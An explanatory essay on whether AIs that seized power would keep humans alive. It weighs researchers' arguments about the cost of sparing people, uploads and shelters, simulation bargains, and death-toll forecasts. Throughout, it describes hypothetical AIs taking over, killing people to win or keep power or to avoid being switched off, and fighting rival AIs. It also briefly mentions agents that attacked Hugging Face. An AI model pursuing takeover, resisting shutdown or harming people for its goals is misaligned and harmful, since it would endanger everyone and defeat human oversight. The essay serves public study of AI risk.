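Removing people might cost the AI nothing. According to Redwood Research's notes, if AIs had effectively all the power and no motive of any kind to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. The AIs might boil the oceans with waste heat, or take apart the living world for energy and materials. People would survive only if the AIs made an effort to protect them. In that case, the third premise is almost certainly true, because the AI would save the cost of protection and spend nothing on removal.

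The premise is weaker for an AI that people could still hurt, because it would have to consider what it could lose in a war. Greenblatt points out that the AI might also lose human allies it needed for a while if it killed people.

But a vulnerable AI might have reasons to kill people that have nothing to do with upkeep. Greenblatt treats deaths from the takeover itself as a separate danger, because killing large numbers of people might help an AI to win power or hold on to it. Another of Caplan's readers made a similar point, that people might be the only thing on Earth that could threaten a very intelligent AI. Low upkeep offers people little protection from an AI that would kill them to avoid being switched off. Greenblatt thinks that only a strong wish to keep people alive, not a small one, could greatly reduce deaths of this kind.

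### Cheaper ways to keep people

An AI willing to spend some resources on keeping humanity going would not have to keep the Earth as it is. It could move people into shelters, or scan their brains and run them as computer simulations, called uploads. Redwood Research's notes rank keeping the Earth intact as the option that takes the most resources, followed by keeping human bodies alive, and then uploads.

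The order is the same for energy. The table is based on the earlier assumption about growing food indoors, and on the assumption that an upload needs about 20 watts, as a living brain does. Better computers might need much less.

| What the AI keeps | Energy it gives up | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| An intact Earth with its sunlight | 174,000 TW | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Everyone alive in shelters | 16 TW | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
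| Everyone as a running upload | 0.16 TW | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Shelters would need about a ten-thousandth as much energy as an intact Earth, and uploads about a hundredth as much as shelters. The table leaves out what it would take to build the shelters and scan the brains, which might matter more than energy to an AI in a hurry.

Greenblatt estimates the share of its eventual resources that an AI would lose by keeping humans alive, and gets a similar gap. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably use up less than a billionth of them, and that keeping people only as uploads might use up about a trillionth. At a loss of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year of delay, an AI would lose a billionth in about five and a half years and a trillionth in about two days. An AI that cared about people just enough to wait a week to keep them alive might therefore scan everyone's brain and then destroy the Earth.

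Many people would not regard being uploaded as survival. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not agree to it and would not accept it on reflection. People who think a copy is a different person would presumably say that even someone who agreed to be uploaded had died.

Storing the scans without running them would take even fewer resources. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* notes that estimates often put the information in a human brain at hundreds of terabytes, and that a gram of DNA can store hundreds of petabytes. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, so a gram could hold roughly a thousand scans, and scans of everyone alive would fit into about eight tonnes of DNA.

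Consensus-1 does something like this. Its robots scan the brains of the people it has killed and keep the copies for study or possible revival, and *AI 2027* remarks in a note that only a few people have "arguably" died. The AI also breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of its work. It has the resources to keep almost any version of humanity it likes, and it chooses one that suits its own goals.

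## Why the AI's attitude to humans matters more than their cost

An AI that has taken over will keep people alive if their survival is worth more to it than the best other use of what they take up. It spares them if

v + b > c,

where v is the value it places on their survival for its own sake, b is anything else it gains by sparing them, such as a payment, minus any danger they pose, and c is the opportunity cost. For a patient AI that nobody can threaten, c may be about a billionth of everything it could ever own. If v + b is zero, the AI removes people to save even that. If v + b is two billionths, it spares them. If v + b is below zero, it would rather be rid of them even if they cost nothing to keep.

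Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the case in which the AI gets nothing from human survival. People often ask why an AI would bother with life on Earth when the Sun has so much more energy. Soares answers that the AI can take both, so all that matters is whether living things yield more energy than harvesting them uses.

He and Yudkowsky apply the same rule to human bodies in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would not spare even the 800 gigawatts that eight billion people need unless it preferred keeping them alive, or the consequences of doing so, to everything else it could do with the power. As with Arnault's $77, the small size of the amount doesn't by itself give the AI a reason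 to give it up.

In reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh that gain, so Soares had skipped the most important question. Soares answered that he had been writing only about an AI that was truly indifferent to humans, and added a sentence to his essay saying so. He agreed that the case for expecting everyone to die also depends on AIs not caring about people.

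Christiano and Soares therefore agree on the arithmetic. If keeping humans alive took a millionth of an AI's resources, a thousand times Christiano's estimate, Soares's indifferent AI would still kill everyone, and an AI willing to use a hundred-thousandth of its resources on people would still spare them. The two disagree about how likely an AI is to care about humans, and about what it would do if it cared a little.

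### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker existing agents get what they want. He thinks humanity spends well over a millionth of its resources this way. A trillionth would be only about $100 a year worldwide, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

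Humans are the only example so far of a highly intelligent species, and they have at least a little kindness, so Christiano finds it strange to be confident that AIs would have a million times less. Human kindness to the powerless evolved without anyone designing it, so developers' inability to reliably give AIs the goals they want doesn't show that AIs will lack kindness. A habit that uses a trillionth of an agent's resources is also too small a drain for evolution or training to remove.

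He also expects AIs to have many messy preferences, which gives kindness many chances to appear. A simple formula illustrates this. If an AI has n independent wants, and each has a probability q of being a wish to help existing people, the chance that it has at least one such wish is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q, the chance that any one want is kindness to humans, is one in a million, the chance that at least one is kindness is about 0.1 per cent for an AI with a thousand wants and 63 per cent for one with a million. An AI that divided its resources equally among a million wants would give each a millionth, a thousand times more than sparing humanity might take. But the wants may not be independent. If training produced them all in much the same way, a million wants could amount to only a handful of independent chances for kindness to arise.

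Christiano understands Yudkowsky to think that people became kind through a series of accidents. Their ancestors had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts, and they understood other people partly by imagining themselves in their place. Aliens might have had different accidents, and machine learning almost certainly involves different ones. Christiano thinks this list supports his own view. If ten separate things each made people a little kinder, kindness can't depend on one rare event, and other minds may have different influences that push them towards kindness. For example, AIs learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for treating people well.

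A sceptic could object that people single out kindness as a trait other minds will share only because they happen to be kind themselves. Christiano accepts that this would be a good objection to the argument that AIs will probably like art because humans do. But any species that built a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would spare them.

Christiano concedes that people and AIs differ in an important way. Evolution shaped human feelings while people's ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. If kindness often reduced an AI's reward during training, the AI would eventually stop being kind. He thinks considerations like this could lower the probability of slight kindness to 50 per cent or somewhat less, but not to almost zero. Humans are only one example, so they are weak evidence that AIs will be kind, and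 his argument is a better reason not to be sure that they won't be.

### Whether slight regard would be the right kind

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks that giving an AI even this much regard for people, and making it last as the AI became superintelligent and reconsidered its goals, would be almost as hard as aligning it completely.

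"Helping people get what they want" could mean many things. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with three hypothetical AIs, which they don't offer as forecasts. One grants every wish within a small energy budget until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. Another governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third counts almost all animals equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.

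An AI's wants could also interfere with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who want to preserve nature would probably still change it if they could, for instance by getting rid of parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly edit them to suit its other wants. So they reject the idea that an AI with some human values would give those values a small share of the future. A superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty might make everyone repeat the same best day for ever.

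Soares doubts that even people are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend it helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He would mean this generously, but the fish never asked for it. An AI could likewise spend a trillionth of its resources on something close to humanity that it liked better.

Christiano replies that most people who tried to help another species would stop if the species objected. An AI could discover that humans don't want to die without a complete theory of what they would want after long reflection. Soares worries about a slower process in which people agree to every change and end up in a condition they would have hated at the start. However, the exchange made him somewhat more willing to believe that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and warp them. He thought Christiano's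 argument could plausibly support a probability of at least one in a thousand for this, and he wasn't sure his own confidence in the bleaker view was above 90 per cent.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects an AI's idea of kindness to change so much as it reflects that today's humans couldn't rely on it. He thinks his own might change too, so that he would eventually give beings alive in 2022 no more weight than others who could exist instead. Christiano finds this a surprising claim about human nature, and doubts that people would lose 99 per cent of their kindness towards existing creatures just by thinking for longer.

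Yudkowsky and Soares's examples give stronger reasons to doubt that people would flourish than to expect them to die. An AI that froze human values as they were in the 2020s would be a terrible ruler, but its subjects would be alive. A wish not to kill anyone leaves less room for interpretation than a wish to give people good lives, though an AI with only the first wish might keep everybody in shelters for ever. The fish example is more worrying for survival, because an AI that merely liked having humans around might find a replacement it liked more.

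An AI might also keep people because they were useful for another goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this is very unlikely to protect them. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they argue that a superintelligence that wanted to learn truths could find better ways to do so than looking after people, whichever truths it wanted. Even if it wanted the sort of thing people say to one another, it might be able to produce more of it without them.

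### From caring slightly to paying a little

Even an AI that cares about people in the right way might not give up the resources needed to keep them alive. Suppose it could reach 4 billion galaxies, and sparing humans meant giving up a billionth of them, or four galaxies. If it valued human survival as much as a tenth of a galaxy, it would refuse. But it would keep humans as uploads if that took only a trillionth of its resources, or 0.004 of a galaxy.

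A critic of Greenblatt's notes on deaths from an AI takeover objected that an AI could prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, yet never choose the world with humans. The AI could always get a few extra galaxies by choosing the other one. The critic compared this to someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. That person doesn't spend 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. They buy only peaches, unless they get tired of peaches or want variety.

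A reader who agreed with much of Greenblatt's reasoning gave an example that shows how easy this is to miss. Commenting on the notes at Redwood Research, the reader imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses, and thought it would give up a small fraction of the reachable universe to avoid killing everyone. But killing 8 billion people would lose the AI 8 billion units, which it could make up with 8 million stars. Four galaxies the size of the Milky Way contain about 400 billion stars, so this AI would kill everyone to get them.

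Greenblatt replies that his critic is describing a slight preference, while he means something else by slight caring. He means that the AI is actually willing to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources on keeping humans alive, even after it learns how many galaxies that is. The difference shows up as an AI gets richer:

| Galaxies the AI can reach | Most it would give up if it values human survival at a tenth of a galaxy | Most it would give up if it will spend two billionths of its resources |
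|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 4 billion | 0.1 | 8 |
| 400 billion | 0.1 | 800 |

If sparing people always takes a billionth of the total, the AI that will give up a fixed amount spares them only in the first row, where a billionth is 0.04 of a galaxy. The AI that will give up a fixed share spares them in all three rows.

Greenblatt's definition answers the objection, but it also makes his claim harder to establish. He has to show that AIs will probably be willing to spend a share of their resources on people, not just that they will prefer people to exist. An AI might be willing to do this if its wants level off as they are satisfied, though Greenblatt says he doesn't assume this. Or it might care about how it treats existing people, and not only about what the universe ends up containing. Greenblatt points out that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by their total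 effect on welfare, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

One critic answered that people respond this way because they are bad at grasping large numbers, and that an advanced AI would need to be better at it. The critic may be right about some people's feelings about charity, but refusing to commit murder in exchange for a galaxy doesn't look like an arithmetical mistake. Still, that refusal is only evidence about humans. An AI that cares solely about the final arrangement of matter would have no objection to murder, and Greenblatt agrees that it would not care about keeping humans alive.

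A weak preference could also disappear over a long plan. Suppose sparing humanity requires an AI to make the same decision at ten separate stages, and it decides to spare people 80 per cent of the time at each. It would spare them at all ten only about 11 per cent of the time. An AI could avoid this by deciding once and sticking to it, but Greenblatt admits that organisations are bad at attending to tiny priorities that differ from their main work. He thinks it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would want to keep people alive and never get round to it.

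### Reasons to kill that have nothing to do with upkeep

Removing people would save an AI so few resources that almost any other motive could outweigh the saving. Soares thinks an AI would want to remove people partly because they might build another superintelligence, which might threaten it even though people alone could not. If leaving people free carried a one in a million chance of losing half its resources, the AI's expected loss would be 500 billionths of its resources, or 500 times what it would use to keep people alive.

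A mature superintelligence could reduce the risk from humans by guarding them instead of killing them. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested giving every person several superintelligent guards. With ten guards per person, each using 1,000 watts, guarding eight billion people would take 80 terawatts, about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Christiano likewise thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. This argument is persuasive once an AI controls the solar system, but an AI that has just seized power may have no guards to spare.

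An AI that has not yet taken over has a stronger reason to kill people than saving the resources needed to keep them alive. If killing most people would raise its chance of a successful takeover from 98 to 99 per cent, killing them would be worth about 1 per cent of everything the AI hoped to gain. That is 10 million times the billionth of its resources it would use to keep them alive. An AI that cared enough to give up a millionth of its resources for people, but no more, would still kill them.

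It is unclear how often killing people would help an AI gain power. Greenblatt notes that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population, because mass killing provokes resistance. A reader objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI might not. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live on mineral wealth don't need many citizens either, and that in *AI 2027* the AI gains power gradually and would have gained little by killing people earlier. His reply is reasonable for an AI that can wait. But an AI that feared discovery, or had rivals close behind, might risk violence.

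Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Suppose two AIs of equal size double their industry every month and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half as large as its rival and gets a third of the universe instead of half. It would lose a sixth of the universe by protecting people, even though the two AIs together would lose almost nothing from a month's delay. Soares is less worried about such contests because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

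Finally, an AI might have strong preferences about humans or the Earth that are bad for people. It could dislike humans, or want to turn specifically the Earth into a giant data centre. Greenblatt thinks an AI might develop odd preferences about people because its training involves them so heavily. For instance, it might want everyone to approve of it and rewire their brains to make sure they did. He considers this fairly unlikely because he expects an AI that thought over its goals to settle on something less specific than the state of the people now alive.

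Critics ask why an AI's slight motives should favour humans. An AI might have a small wish to make the Earth beautiful or save its ecosystems, and people could be in the way. Greenblatt answers that an AI could do almost anything to the Earth and would need few resources to keep its inhabitants alive elsewhere. That answer only helps if the AI also wants to save those people.

### Whether others would pay for humans

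An AI with no regard for people might spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. It might expect to meet aliens who would give it resources in exchange for living humans or scans of their brains. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces a stranger proposal, which relies on simulations, to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson. Humans who had kept control of their own AI, perhaps in another part of a very large universe, would simulate misaligned AIs that believed they had taken over, and would reward the ones that spared people. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people in case it was.

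The AI would need to expect a large reward for sparing people. If it thought there was a one in a million chance that it was in a simulation, and sparing people meant giving up four galaxies if it was not, the reward would have to be worth about 4 million galaxies. If it put the chance at one in a thousand, about 4,000 galaxies would be enough.

The AI would also have to believe that the people running the simulations would give it what they promised. David Matolcsi wants to commit now to giving up a small part of the universe in this way, because he is afraid of AI killing everyone he knows. He worries that a million years after surviving, he might no longer think the deal was worth ten planets. He expects he would keep his word, but an AI deciding whether to spare humanity would have to expect that too.

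Soares objects that anyone rich enough to pay for humans could buy countless other things, and he sees no reason for them to choose humans over giant gold obelisks. He accepts that friendly aliens might buy stored brain scans, but the AI could kill everyone first and sell the scans later. People would then owe their survival to the aliens' charity, since they would have had nothing to trade. Buyers might prefer stored copies, which would keep more options open. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider as bad as death.

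In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 75 per cent chance that trade of this kind would make keeping people alive worthwhile for an AI, assuming the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers it more for something else. He gave only about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about people, apart from any trade, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on them. Much of his optimism about survival therefore depends on trade with parties nobody has ever encountered.

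### How many people would die

Forecasts of deaths after a takeover differ mainly because forecasters disagree about what AIs will want. All the figures below are personal judgements. Greenblatt (2025) guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 per cent of people would die, averaging over all the ways it could go, and he puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25 per cent. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent. He describes his notes as fairly low-effort.

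He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from trade, and about an 80 per cent chance that a small motive would be enough. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that AIs have such a motive and that it is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

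He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction from AIs that actively want people dead or drastically altered. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he puts the chance that the takeover itself does at 5 per cent. This brings the total chance of extinction to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of all people. He later raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill most people to about 35 per cent.

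The same calculation shows how much depends on the AI's attitude. The reader who proposed the example with stars gave at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AIs would have any motive to spare people. If 15 per cent replaces Greenblatt's 85 and the cost of keeping people alive stays the same, the chance that a small motive exists and suffices falls from about 70 per cent to about 12.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies rushed to build it. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. One commenter objected to similar warnings from Soares, arguing that most people care more about whether their families will be killed than about who ends up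 with the galaxies. Christiano thinks a takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions, and believes the case against risking one is strong enough even if death isn't nearly certain.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expects about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs take over. He thinks Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest survive. He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids can limit deaths for a while, but once they fail, deaths rise sharply. He compares this to airliner accidents, where most kill nobody but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

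The comparison is a fair reason to think intermediate death tolls are unlikely, but it doesn't show whether nobody or everybody would die. The argument about resistance also assumes that people could still threaten an AI that had taken over. If the AI had already disarmed them, it could move them into shelters before heating the oceans and would have no need to exterminate them.

Levin also gives forecasts that don't assume a takeover. He puts a 29 per cent chance on extinction or on a tiny remnant of humanity living in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance on superintelligence killing between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance on it killing fewer than 1 per cent. He doesn't explain how he gets from these to 89 per cent. But if AIs take over in the first two cases, and half of humanity dies in the 8 per cent case, expected deaths given a takeover are

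(29 + 4) / 37 = 89 per cent.

His 29 per cent is therefore not a rival to Greenblatt's 25 per cent, which does assume a takeover.

Levin's most basic disagreement is with the idea that a misaligned AI would calculate at all. He writes that when present systems defy people, they usually seem to be hallucinating, behaving psychotically or playing a character who knows it is evil, rather than weighing human lives against galaxies. He imagines a superintelligence whose physics experiment upsets its whole understanding of the world and drives it to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself.

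More capable AIs may be less erratic, since developers select them for getting things done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, seem to have had a definite purpose. But a capable AI can still behave strangely in unfamiliar situations. If an AI attacked people because it had slipped into playing a villain, it would not have considered the cost of keeping them alive, so offering to cover that cost would be unlikely to stop it.
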